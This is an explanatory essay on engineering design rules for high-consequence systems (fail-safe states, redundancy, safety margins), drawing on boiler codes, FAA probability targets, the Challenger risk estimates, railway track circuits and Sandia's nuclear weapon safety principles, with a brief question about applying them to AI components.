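# Design rules for high-consequence systems under deadline pressure

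## High-consequence systems and three kinds of design rule

A high-consequence system is one in which a single failure can kill many people or do irreversible damage. The usual examples are nuclear reactors, nuclear weapons, airliners and large chemical plants. The engineers who build them commit themselves to design rules, which are binding requirements on construction set before anyone judges a particular design. Three such rules appear in almost every field: a part that fails should leave the system in a safe condition, no vital function should depend on a single part, and a structure should be stronger than its expected load requires.

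Definitions of a high-consequence system differ. *The Pentagon-S process*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, the American laboratory responsible for the systems engineering of nuclear weapons, includes any application in which a product's failure could cause significant loss of life, environmental damage, financial loss or political repercussions. A bank's payment computer qualifies under that definition. The textbook chapter *Reliability Engineering for High-Consequence Systems* uses an economic test, which requires failure to be so severe that its cost almost always outweighs the cost of preventing it. Mass death and irreversible damage are central cases under either definition, because later compensation cannot undo them.

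### Why learning from failure is not enough

Manufacturers improve ordinary products, such as toasters, by changing the parts that fail. *What is Surety*, a 1999 brochure from Sandia National Laboratories, places these products on the lowest of four levels of surety, the laboratory's word for confidence that a system will operate exactly as planned, even in unexpected circumstances. At this level, a warranty, insurance or a replacement is enough to remedy a failure. Commercial air travel is on the second level because trained people adapt to what goes wrong. The third level adds engineered measures, such as the automatic cooling of a reactor. The top level, to which the brochure assigns modern nuclear weapons, relies as far as possible on the laws of nature and mathematics alone. The brochure argues for the higher levels on the grounds that a system has few ways to work as intended and many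 more ways to fail, so for the gravest systems engineers must study even failures that traditional engineering would dismiss as too unlikely.

Aviation owes much of its safety to the other method, which engineers call fly-fix-fly, but this meant learning from frequent accidents. Between 1946 and 1950, American carriers had a major accident every 16 days on average, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. Flight recorders then gave investigators the data used to develop devices such as the ground-proximity warning. Steam power had gone through something similar a century earlier. *Engineering a Safer World*, a book on system safety, describes how engineers quickly came to understand the steam in the cylinder but not the corrosion and build-up of pressure in the boiler. Boilers kept exploding until well after 1850, and adding safety devices did not help because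 nobody knew what the devices had to guard against.

SEBoK's *System Safety*, an article in an online reference work for systems engineers, says that safety engineering still often happens in reaction to accidents after a system has entered service.

Fly-fix-fly could work for aircraft because each crash killed a limited number of people and many similar aircraft were flying, so the lesson from one crash protected the rest. Neither condition holds for a reactor beside a city or for a spacecraft, which, as *Engineering a Safer World* points out, may take ten years and up to a billion dollars to build and can be lost in a few minutes. The book recommends that engineers still learn from accidents but put more of their effort into preventing the first one, which means deciding what to guard against before there is an accident to study.

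### A tank with two valves and a thick wall

An invented example illustrates the three rules. A launch site keeps a lorry-sized tank of compressed air next to the hall where four hundred people assemble rockets. The air drives the site's heavy clamps and valves. A diesel compressor fills the tank to a working pressure of 10 bar, roughly ten times atmospheric pressure. If left running, the compressor could burst the tank, which would bring down the hall.

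A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Here it is any pressure greater than the wall can hold. The best option is to eliminate the hazard, which Leveson (2006) ranks ahead of every other measure in her MIT lecture notes, *Basic Design for Safety Principles*. The team could drive the clamps with electric motors or move the tank a kilometre away. Suppose it can do neither. The three rules deal with the hazard that remains.

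These three kinds of rule are a selection from a longer list. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 principles from the literature and sorts them under four headings, including "safe fail" and "safety reserves". An earlier essay, *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006), names four practices common to many fields: inherently safe design, safety factors, mechanisms that shut a system down when something fails, and chains of independent barriers. Inherently safe design is another name for elimination, and the other three practices correspond closely to the rules on the tank.

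The team fits a relief valve that an electromagnet holds shut against a spring. When a sensor reads more than 11 bar, a switch cuts the current and the spring opens the valve. A power cut has the same effect. The tank then empties, and it stays empty even if the compressor keeps running, because the air escapes through the open valve. An empty tank is this system's safe state, meaning a condition it can reach and stay in without causing serious harm. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on occupational safety, gives the opening of a pressure valve as an example of the same approach. A design that goes to its safe state when a part fails is fail-safe. Whether this design is safe depends on what the tank contains. If it held chlorine, opening the valve would gas the hall, and the team would have to find another safe state or do without one.

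Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a function. In the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) glossary, the alternatives can be identical or diverse, as long as any one of them can do the job whatever has happened to the others. The team chooses diverse alternatives. Its second valve is a disc that a stiff spring presses onto an opening, with no magnet, sensor or switch. At 12 bar, the air pushes the disc up and escapes. When the pressure drops, the disc settles back onto the opening.

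Finally, the team orders a wall that can hold 40 bar, although it expects the tank to hold only 10. This is overdesign, which means deliberately building in more strength than the expected demand requires. The safety margin is the difference between the two pressures, 30 bar. Engineers also use their ratio, called the safety factor, which here is 40 divided by 10, or 4.

| What goes wrong | Valve that opens without power | Spring-loaded valve | Thick wall |
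|---|---|---|---|
| The electricity fails and the compressor runs on | Opens and empties the tank | Keeps the pressure near 12 bar; the tank stays full | Delays the burst |
| The sensor sticks at a low reading | Stays shut | Opens at 12 bar | Delays the burst |
| A weld has half its intended strength | Stays shut | Stays shut | Holds, with 20 bar of strength against 10 |
| Ice blocks the vent pipe that both valves share | Opens, but no air escapes | Opens, but no air escapes | Delays the burst |

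The spring-loaded valve gives some protection in a power cut. It stops the pressure from rising, but it leaves a full tank, a running compressor and dead instruments beside four hundred people, all depending on one disc and one spring. Only the fail-safe valve brings the system to rest. The stuck sensor defeats that valve because the electrical circuit still works, so the current flows and the magnet holds. Neither valve protects against the bad weld, because the defect is in the steel and the pressure is normal.

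The ice in the last row is a common-cause failure, one event that disables several redundant parts together. It also shows a drawback of overdesign. *Engineering a Safer World* notes that a stronger tank of this kind fails less often, but when it does fail, the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse. The book uses this point to distinguish reliability, the probability that a thing meets its requirements, from safety, the absence of accidents. Strengthening the wall makes the tank more reliable and usually, but not always, safer.

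### The same tank with a delivery date

Now the site's director announces that the first rocket will fly on a fixed day, five months away.

During the weeks of testing, crews constantly switch the electricity off and on. Every interruption empties the tank, which takes three hours to refill. A technician suggests a battery to hold the relief valve shut through short power cuts. The idea is sensible, but in a long power cut the battery would keep holding the valve shut while the sensor is dead. Leveson observes that people are less likely to bypass a protection system on purpose when returning to normal operation is quick and easy, which a three-hour refill is not.

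The spring-loaded valve is fourteen weeks late from its supplier. The first valve has passed every test, and the second would, according to Leveson, add weight, maintenance and a greater chance of operating when nothing is wrong. Then an inspector finds that the mill rolled the plate for the wall too thin, so the tank will hold 30 bar instead of 40. A replacement would take more than five months. Thirty bar is still three times the working pressure, and nobody can name an accident that the missing 10 bar would have prevented, but nobody could have named one in advance anyway. According to Hansson, safety factors exist partly to compensate for mistakes in the theory, undiscovered failure mechanisms and human error in the design.

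In each case, keeping the rule brings a certain, immediate delay and expense. The benefit is avoiding an accident, but nobody can see whether the accident would have happened without the rule. Experience does little to correct this, as an invented example shows. Suppose that leaving out the second valve adds a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that the tank bursts. If ten launch sites go without the valve for ten years, there is about a 90 per cent chance (0.999 to the hundredth power) that none has a burst and the managers finish the decade with a clean record and some money saved. They would still have taken a terrible gamble, because if a burst kills all four hundred people in the hall, the expected toll over those hundred site-years is about 40 deaths.

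That is much of the reason for having rules instead of making a fresh calculation each time. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, and an analyst who shows that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life saved. He argues that a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong, and the result would then be a disaster. The owners of the *Titanic* had trusted a hull with sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger, and the ship carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board. The 2026 paper *Beyond Normal Accidents* notes that designers can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking, which is a further advantage.

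Some exceptions may still be justified. The tank's designers may have asked for more than they needed, and a standard can allow engineers to take the schedule into account. AcqNotes' *System Safety*, a guide to American defence procurement, summarises the military standard MIL-STD-882E, under which engineers who cannot eliminate a hazard should reduce its risk to the lowest acceptable level within the constraints of cost, schedule and performance. A formal exception is called a waiver, which gives permission to proceed although a rule is not met. In its software handbook, NASA uses the term only for a documented release from a requirement that is already under configuration control, meaning that nobody may change it without approval. It calls the same release at an earlier stage a "deviation". A waiver at least leaves a document that someone can question later, whereas there may be no record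 of a battery that a technician wires in on a Friday afternoon.

Even a ferry timetable can produce the effect. On the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the first officer normally stayed on deck until a crewman had closed the bow doors. On the day the ship capsized off Zeebrugge, he had gone back to the wheelhouse before it left its moorings, in order to keep to the schedule. *Engineering a Safer World* adds that this was common practice. Larger organisations face the same pressure. A 2014 Sandia report, *Assuring Quality in High-Consequence Engineering*, warns that cuts to budgets and schedules put quality at risk where it depends heavily on staff competence.

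The pressure a deadline creates depends on who set it. A minister who has promised a launch before the national holiday can withdraw the promise. The people who would then face embarrassment, and possibly a lost election, are not the ones who work next to the tank.

A deadline set by a commercial rival is vaguer. Managers guess it from rumours about the other firm's progress, so it can move closer overnight. Neither firm would lose its place if both took another three months, but each is afraid of being the only one to wait.

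Unlike other deadlines, a planetary launch window is one that nobody can negotiate. Earth and Mars come into suitable positions about once every 26 months, and a team that misses the window has to store its spacecraft until the next one. But planners know the date many years ahead and can work out the cost of missing it, which is roughly two years of wages and storage. This makes it the easiest kind of deadline to plan for. A minister or company board that calls its own date immovable could move it, but would prefer to avoid the consequences.

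The record of real projects can partly show whether organisations keep to the rules under such deadlines. A second question is whether rules developed for mechanical systems still work for AI components. *Predictable Safety in the Control of High Consequence Systems* describes how Sandia's engineers applied safety principles from nuclear weapons to the controls of a gas furnace, so the principles can carry over from one physical machine to another. But the Nautilus Institute's *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war* attributes the prevention of accidental detonations partly to simple mechanical systems, which could provide very high assurance. Software has already made such assurance harder to achieve. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, the Mars Polar Lander crashed because its software mistook the normal jolt of the unfolding legs for a landing and shut down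 the engines. The legs and the software both met their specifications, so a second copy of either would have behaved the same way. An AI component learns its behaviour from data, and no engineer writes a full specification of that behaviour.

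## How the rules are set

Most design rules start from an accident or a target. The American boiler code followed an explosion in a shoe factory. The limit on dangerous failures in airliners comes from a calculation that British officials made for Concorde in the 1960s, before it had carried a passenger. A rule of either kind binds no one until a legislature or regulator adopts it.

### The shoe factory and the boiler code

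By 1890 the United States had about 100,000 boilers, and a typical engine took steam at 80 pounds per square inch, up from 30 in 1850. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) was founded in 1880, and more than 2,000 boilers exploded in its first decade, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. That is about one boiler in 500 each year, even measured against the 1890 total. Yet no state had a legal code for boilers, according to ASME's *Engineering History*.

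The R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, kept an old boiler to use when the newer one needed maintenance. In March 1905 the old boiler exploded and shot up through three floors and the roof. The building collapsed on the workers, burning coals set fire to the wreckage, and gas from broken pipes fed the flames. Fifty-eight people died. ASME's histories date the explosion to 10 March, but *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), which an insurer published in The Locomotive the following month, gives 20 March and is more likely to be right.

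C. E. Roberts, a manager at the same insurer, Hartford Steam Boiler, told the investigation that he had learned of no carelessness and that the defect was "impossible to discover" (J. F. Ahern, *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel*, 2015). If he was right, punishing careless owners would not have saved the factory. Someone had to decide beforehand how makers should build a boiler, how much pressure to allow and who should inspect it.

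Massachusetts passed an act on the operation and inspection of boilers in 1907, despite makers' complaints of needless government interference, and a five-man board published its rules the next year. Other states wrote their own rules. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes a speaker who had seen a boiler with twenty-two stamps, one for each state standard. A manufacturer selling across state lines had good reason to prefer one strict rule to many different ones. In 1911 ASME's president, Edward Meier, proposed a common code. Meier ran a boiler company, and the code committee's chairman, John Stevens, had sat on the Massachusetts board, according to ASME's account of the code.

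The committee's text came out in 1915 and had 114 small pages. ASME is a private society, so it could not force anyone to follow the code. State legislatures made it mandatory by writing it into law. According to ASME, 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province have adopted parts of it. By 2001 the code had passed 16,000 pages, and 12 of its 28 books dealt with parts for nuclear power plants.

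### One in a billion

A regulator who starts from a target must decide how often a disaster may happen, then divide that allowance among the parts of the machine. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, recounts how the British Civil Aviation Authority did this.

1. Severe accidents were happening about once in every million flight hours.
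2. The authority estimated roughly that a tenth of them came from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems. Systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours.
3. It assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, meaning states such as a total loss of flight control that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. Sharing the allowance equally gives each condition one in a billion per flight hour.

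The authority added the third step later. For Concorde, it had limited the combined probability of all catastrophic conditions without setting a limit for each one, but calculating the total proved impractical. The figure of a hundred conditions was chosen without a count, so that engineers could analyse one condition at a time. If a modern airliner had a thousand such conditions, each exactly at its limit, systems alone would cause one severe accident per million hours, which is the entire accident rate the authority began with.

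The FAA adopted the approach in its first circular on the subject, *System Design Analysis* (1982), and its 2024 guidance keeps the same values. A catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that its probability is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. The FAA interprets "on the order of" loosely and may accept a result three times higher.

The FAA defines "extremely improbable" as not expected to happen in the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. This definition fits the numerical limit of one in a billion per flight hour less well than it seems to. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, a single condition at the limit has about a 7 per cent chance of occurring over the fleet's 75 million hours, so nobody would expect it. A hundred such conditions would together produce seven or eight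 disasters on average. Manufacturers presumably keep most conditions well below the limit, and the FAA has left the values alone on the grounds that decades of service have shown the resulting level of safety to be acceptable. It also denies that the figures are goals for the accident rate, and it will not accept a calculation of one in a billion on its own when experience indicates that the failure can happen.

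### Why one failure must never be enough

The FAA requires applicants to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely the failure, and to show that the result would not be catastrophic. It would therefore normally reject a design in which one broken bolt would crash the aircraft, even if the manufacturer calculated that the bolt would break only once in ten billion flight hours, a tenth of the target rate.

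The regulator does not rely on such calculations alone because they contain too much variability and uncertainty. No one can observe a bolt for ten billion hours, so its failure rate has to be estimated from a model of the metal and the load, which may not account for a bad batch of steel. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, a rate a manufacturer can observe, the chance that both fail in a given hour is one in ten billion. This result depends on the parts being independent, so the FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that the failures are independent. On the compressed-air tank, the ice in the shared vent would count as one failure even though it disabled two valves.

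A part can also fail without anyone noticing, which leaves the aircraft one more failure away from disaster. The FAA wants designers to eliminate these hidden failures where practical, and it limits how long the remaining ones can go unnoticed. The failure rate multiplied by the time between checks should not exceed 1 in 1,000, so a part that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours.

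The rules allow exceptions. An applicant may leave out a single failure if any knowledgeable and experienced person would conclude that it would not occur, but may not use probabilities to argue this. Cabin evacuation equipment is exempt from the numerical scheme. The FAA requires particular design features instead, because evacuations vary too much for it to define suitable scenarios for a calculation.

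Nuclear regulators apply a similar rule, the single-failure criterion, to reactor safety systems. A system such as emergency cooling must still work when any one of its components has failed. Unlike aircraft designers, who start with a working aircraft and consider one failure, reactor designers must assume that an accident such as a burst pipe has already happened and that one part of the equipment meant to deal with it has also failed.

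The requirement for American nuclear weapons also starts from an accident, but it sets a numerical limit on the probability of detonation. According to *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011), the Department of Energy requires that, before a weapon receives the signals that enable it, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation not exceed one in a million per credible accident. A separate limit of one in a billion applies over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. Because the first limit assumes the accident has happened, designers cannot count careful pilots or good roads toward meeting it.

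Accidents had given the weapon designers reason for this. In 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs, exposing them to much the same conditions as a deliberate release. According to Donnell, early safety had relied on untested beliefs about damaged weapons, such as that soldered joints would come apart or that a short circuit would produce a dud. Later tests showed that the hardware behaved unpredictably and could let electricity through to the charging circuits.

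Sandia now requires at least three independent safety subsystems in each weapon, built on physical principles such as keeping stray electricity away from the detonators. *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) explains how these subsystems produce the official numbers. Each may fail no more than once in 1,000 times. Two of them work in accidents, which gives a combined limit of one in a million. The third, for normal conditions, lowers the limit to one in a billion. Multiplying the figures is valid only if the subsystems fail independently. Brewer says that Sandia "asserts" each of these values and cannot prove them by testing.

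### Levels A to E

Engineers can often measure how frequently metal parts wear out and break. A mistake in a program, however, is present from the start and produces a wrong result whenever an input triggers it. The FAA calls such mistakes errors, which may cause failures but are not failures themselves. Engineers used to find errors by testing a system exhaustively, but a complex, integrated system has too many states to test or even list.

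For such systems the FAA accepts a graded discipline called development assurance. Engineers first ask, for each function of the aircraft, what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly. The worst outcome determines the severity class, which determines how rigorously they must develop the software. DO-178, the industry standard for airborne software that the FAA recognises, labels the grades with letters.

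| Severity of failure | Effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Death or serious injury of a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000, with no calculation required | D |
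| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |

A program that adjusts the cabin reading lights would normally be at level E. If the same computer could also move the rudder, the team would have to show that a fault in the lighting program cannot spread, or develop that program to the higher level required for rudder control. Assurance work includes checking that the requirements are correct and complete, that the design meets them, and that it keeps faults from spreading. This takes more time and evidence at level A than at level D, so the assurance level is an obvious place to look for ways to save time when a project is late.

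The letter in the table describes how much work the developers did to find errors. Nobody has measured the failure rate, so level A does not mean that the software fails less than once in a billion hours, although the table can give that impression.

### Three billion hours without a failure

It would take about 342,000 years of running without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system's failure rate is no higher than one in a billion per hour. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−rate × T). The test must be long enough that a system with exactly the one-in-a-billion rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it without a failure. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so T is about 3 divided by one billionth, or three billion hours.

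Running a thousand copies in parallel cuts the time to 342 years. The hypothetical fleet of 1,000 airliners, flying a combined three million hours a year, would need a thousand years and would carry passengers throughout.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using a slightly different example. They calculated how long a tester would wait, on average, to see one failure if the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight were one in a billion. The wait would be more than 1.1 million years with one unit, and still 114 years with 10,000 units.

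Butler and Finelli also tried a shortcut, which was to fix each bug as it appeared, plot how quickly the program improved and extend the line. In one experiment, removing six bugs cut a program's chance of failing on a given input from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. Extending that line, they found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the target. The last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear, even if the line stayed straight that far beyond the data.

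Their own calculations make an exception for a system that receives only one input a day and that a tester can exercise in a tenth of a second, which would need little more than a year of testing. This does not help with flight controls, which take in ten or more inputs every second. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, was more hopeful. Writing from Britain's defence research laboratory, he argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that a team that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. He accepted that quantification is unlikely to be practical in every case. His argument is a good reason to measure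 reliability where possible, but it does not solve the one-in-a-billion problem.

For nuclear weapons, testing becomes impractical at far less demanding failure limits. Brewer says it would take about 700 tests without a failure to give just 50 per cent confidence that one subsystem meets its limit of 1 in 1,000, and then only for one set of conditions. Donnell adds that such tests often destroy the hardware and that no number of them could cover every possible accident. With a rule against single failures, an inspector can check the drawings before anyone builds the weapon or the aircraft.

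### NASA and the numbers

NASA went further than the FAA and for years used almost no calculated probabilities. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traces this to the Apollo programme, when NASA hired General Electric to calculate the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home. The answer was less than 5 per cent. According to Haggai Cohen, then NASA's deputy chief engineer, the administrator feared the damage if the figure became public and disbanded the effort. Will Willoughby, who ran reliability and safety for Apollo, still maintained in 1989 that statistics "have no place in engineering anywhere". He argued that a test shows only how a part behaves under particular conditions and can give engineers a false sense of security, so they should focus on the design.

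The Apollo record gives him some support. Crews set out to land on the Moon seven times and succeeded six times, and all seven crews came home. If the true chance of success had been 5 per cent, a record at least that good would occur about once in ten million tries. The comparison is rough because the engineers kept improving the design after the study, but the estimate was badly wrong for the spacecraft that flew.

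NASA relied instead on failure modes and effects analysis. Engineers ask how each piece of hardware could fail and rank the worst result: Criticality 1 if it threatens the crew or the vehicle, 2 if it threatens the mission, 3 for anything less. This produces a list of dangerous parts but does not indicate which are likely to fail.

NASA could not completely avoid numerical risk estimates for the Space Shuttle. It planned to launch the Galileo probe with plutonium on board, and a presidential directive required an estimate of the risk of a launch disaster.

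| Estimate | Chance of disaster | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1979–82 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 per launch | Rocket history, which a NASA-led project committee then adjusted |
| Teledyne, 1983 | About 1 in 100 for the boosters | Track record of solid-fuel rockets |
| NASA's Johnson Space Center, 1985 | 1 in 100,000 for a fracture in a booster's case or joints | Engineering judgement |
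| Planning Research Corp., 1988 | 1 in 78, give or take a factor of two, up to release of the payload | Reassessment after *Challenger* |

The Wiggins study found that other solid-fuel rockets failed catastrophically once in every 34 to 59 launches. The committee overseeing the contract decided that newer motors would do better and told the analysts to assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each booster, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. Teledyne objected that this had "no quantitative justification at all".

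*Challenger* broke up in January 1986, on the Shuttle's twenty-fifth flight, after hot gas burned through the seals in a booster joint. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission, found that working engineers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 and managers at about 1 in 100,000. By the managers' estimate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Weeks after the accident, the chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a House hearing that the real risk would be 1 in 100,000, "and that is our design objective". He was presenting the agency's target as an estimate of the actual risk. By the time the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

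The engineers and Teledyne came close to the right answer without an elaborate theory, because they could draw on the history of earlier boosters. NASA's rejection of statistics did harm because, with no policy calling for numbers, the agency did not track how long components had run. Nobody had systematically compared seal damage with launch temperature either, and the commission kept asking why. A National Research Council committee reported in 1988 that the failure-mode lists had been the sole basis for every engineering waiver, while analysts left the wider hazard studies of some dangerous subsystems untouched for years.

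Calculation can mislead too, because a model covers only the failures its builders thought of, and a sponsor can change an inconvenient input, as happened to Wiggins. The evidence favours using probabilities to rank dangers, and to estimate risks where there is a record to check them against. For rockets, that means risks of around 1 in 100. NASA had no record that could have confirmed the figure of 1 in 100,000 per launch, so a design rule was the better protection.

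The rule also has to be the right one. Each joint on *Challenger*'s boosters had two rubber seals, a primary and a backup, and the same hot gas burned through both. Under the FAA's definition, losing both seals would count as a single failure unless the designers could show that the seals would fail independently.

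## Safe failure modes

When the seals in *Challenger*'s booster burned through, nothing in the design could bring the Shuttle to a safe state, because nobody can switch off a burning solid-fuel rocket. Railway engineers had an easier problem, since a stopped train is usually safe. They designed their signalling so that its most common faults stop the traffic.

### The track circuit

A track circuit detects whether a train is on a stretch of line, called a section, and keeps other trains out of it.

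1. Insulating joints separate the rails of the section from those of its neighbours.
2. At one end of the section, a battery feeds current into the two rails.
3. At the other end, the current passes through the coil of a relay, which is an electrically operated switch, and returns along the second rail.
4. The magnetised coil lifts a metal arm, which closes another circuit. Only then can the signal at the entrance to the section show "clear".
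5. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails directly. Most of the current takes this easier path, the coil weakens, the arm falls under its own weight and the signal shows "stop".

A broken wire or a dead battery also cuts off current to the coil, which produces "stop". A maintenance crew may then spend an hour looking for the fault while passengers wait, but no train enters a section that might be occupied.

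A designer could have wired the system the other way round, so that a train completes a circuit and the current sets the signal to "stop". The two designs would use much the same parts, fail about as often and behave identically when everything works. In the second design, however, a dead battery would go unnoticed and leave the signal at "clear" with a train in the section.

The track circuit protects against faults that cut off current to the relay, but much less well against faults that leave current flowing or add it. Rust or crushed leaves can insulate a train's wheels from the rails, so the relay stays energised. In 1988 a loose wire near Clapham Junction in London fed current to a relay while a train stood in the section. The signal behind the train did not turn red, and 35 people died in the collision that followed.

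Leveson gives other railway examples, such as the semaphore signal, whose arm goes to "stop" if its cable breaks. Her general rule is that dangerous states should be hard to enter and safe ones easy. A nuclear plant's shutdown software can follow this rule by keeping its variables set to "trip", the command to shut down, until something deliberately changes them.

### Passive and active protection

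Many nuclear reactors shut down in much the same way as the signal. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold up neutron-absorbing control rods. If an operator presses a button or the power fails, the current stops and the rods drop into the core within a few seconds, ending the chain reaction.

Leveson calls a safeguard passive if it keeps a system safe just by being there, or if it falls into a safe state when it fails. An active safeguard has to detect a dangerous condition and then correct it. Mechanisms for detection and recovery are less reliable than the physical principles, such as gravity, that passive safeguards rely on.

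Brewer defines passive safety more strictly. He sums up an active feature, such as an airbag, as "Do something!" and a passive one, such as a physical barrier, as "Do nothing!" Under this definition the falling control rod is active because it has to move. The distinction matters in practice because a rod can jam in a bent channel, while a wall has no moving parts. Brewer ranks inherent safety highest and passive safety next, but he accepts active features where the physics behind them is solid for every condition the system may meet.

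An active system also needs constant checking. Control Global's *Exploit inherent safety first*, an article in a trade magazine for control engineers, considers how to stop flammable gas from entering a building if a pipe inside breaks. Gas monitors around the building could trigger an automatic valve to close. According to the article, staff at a power plant must test every sensor, relay, logic card and valve in such a chain. They cannot close some of the valves while the plant is running, so they either test them during the few weeks of a refuelling shutdown or test the chain in overlapping pieces.

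Leveson adds that detectors need to be extremely reliable when a system has no passive way to reach a safe state. Engineers may therefore add equipment that simulates the danger to test the detector, then a monitor to check that the tests are taking place. Each addition brings new parts that can fail. Passive protection avoids much of this added complexity, but it restricts the designer and is not always feasible.

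### Sandia's three principles

Early nuclear weapons were inherently safe for most of their lives. According to Donnell, crews kept the fissile material apart from the high explosive until shortly before use, so an accident could not cause a nuclear explosion. From the late 1950s, designers sealed both into one unit. The new weapons needed less maintenance and crews could use them sooner, but everything needed for a nuclear explosion was permanently in place.

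Safety then depended partly on a switch that interrupted the firing circuit. According to Donnell's slides, 25 of these switches operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981 because of equipment malfunction or human error. Designers could not simply make the weapon harder to operate, because Sandia must also ensure that it works whenever the president authorises its use.

The laboratory's answer combines three principles.

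- Isolation means separating the parts essential to a detonation from any energy that could set them off. A barrier surrounds those parts, and locked switches in the barrier block the intended path.
- Incompatibility means unlocking the switches only with energy or information that an accident will not duplicate. A crash can supply plenty of electricity, but it is very unlikely to supply the particular pattern of signals that indicates human intent.
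- Inoperability means that an essential part predictably stops working under severe conditions. If it is certain to fail before the barrier does, the weapon is dead by the time stray energy gets in.

Donnell's slides illustrate this with a fire. A switch in the barrier, called a stronglink, holds until it reaches 1,100 degrees Fahrenheit. A capacitor essential to firing, called a weaklink, fails permanently at 300 degrees. The designers arranged for the weaklink to fail first, so the weapon can no longer work by the time the stronglink fails.

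The official failure limits also assume that the safety subsystems are independent. Brewer (2014), in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, defines two states as independent if knowing that one has occurred says nothing about the likelihood of the other. Coin tosses meet this definition because the rules are fixed and anyone can repeat the toss thousands of times. Weapon accidents are rare and have no fixed rules, so Brewer looks for differences in design that make a shared failure unlikely:

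- Functional differences include the use of different materials, mechanisms or types of energy.
- Differences in timing can also help. In his example, one interlock takes ten seconds to operate, while another locks itself again unless something operates it within 300 milliseconds.
- Physical separation puts a barrier between the two features.

Brewer also suggests asking whether changing the signal that unlocks one safety feature would force engineers to modify a second. If it would, the two may not be independent. He concedes that such judgements are subjective when data are scarce. Because of common-cause failure, he warns analysts not to rely on independence without a rigorous technical case.

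### Any accident instead of a list

The accident at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana in December 1964 shows the difficulty with lists. According to the official account, which Donnell reproduces, a B-58 bomber was taxiing on an icy runway when the aircraft ahead increased power. The jet blast, the ice and the bomber pilot's use of power during a turn sent the bomber off the taxiway. A landing wheel hit a concrete box containing electrical equipment, the bomber caught fire, and parts of its five nuclear weapons burned.

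An analyst might have listed a runway fire, but probably not this sequence. Donnell says designers should expect fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity in a single accident, possibly in the worst order. Those four hazards can occur in 24 different orders, and each can also vary in severity and direction.

Sandia therefore aims for what it calls assured safety, meaning that the design is safe in any accident, foreseen or not. *A thematic approach to system safety*, a journal article from the laboratory, claims that with this method engineers do not have to know how intense an accident could become, or analyse and test a large array of scenarios. In the fire example, they do not have to predict the hottest possible fire, because a hotter fire also destroys the capacitor.

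The claim is a little too strong. A fire that heated the weapon unevenly could in principle reach the barrier first, and parts do not all fail at exactly the temperature in the specification. *Probability of loss of assured safety in temperature dependent systems* (2006) treats the order of failure as uncertain and calculates the probability that the barrier fails too early, using the temperature of each part over time and the variation in failure temperatures. Engineers therefore still have to study how heat reaches the parts. Brewer is more careful and promises only the fewest specific assumptions about the accident. Even so, Sandia has made a considerable gain by replacing a long list of scenarios with a short list of physical claims that people can check.

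### A gas furnace

*Predictable Safety in the Control of High Consequence Systems* uses a gas furnace control to contrast Sandia's method with ordinary practice. The main danger in a furnace is that unburned gas collects and then ignites.

Early gas burners had a pilot light, a small flame that lit the main burner, but no device to check that it was burning. If the pilot had gone out, the main gas still came on when the building needed heat. ACHR News' *Troubleshooting the Standing Pilot Safety System*, an article for heating technicians, describes the resulting explosions, fires and burned eyebrows. Manufacturers responded with the thermocouple, a pair of different metals that generates a small voltage when the pilot flame heats it. In a common design, that voltage holds the gas valve open. When the flame goes out, the thermocouple cools and the valve closes.

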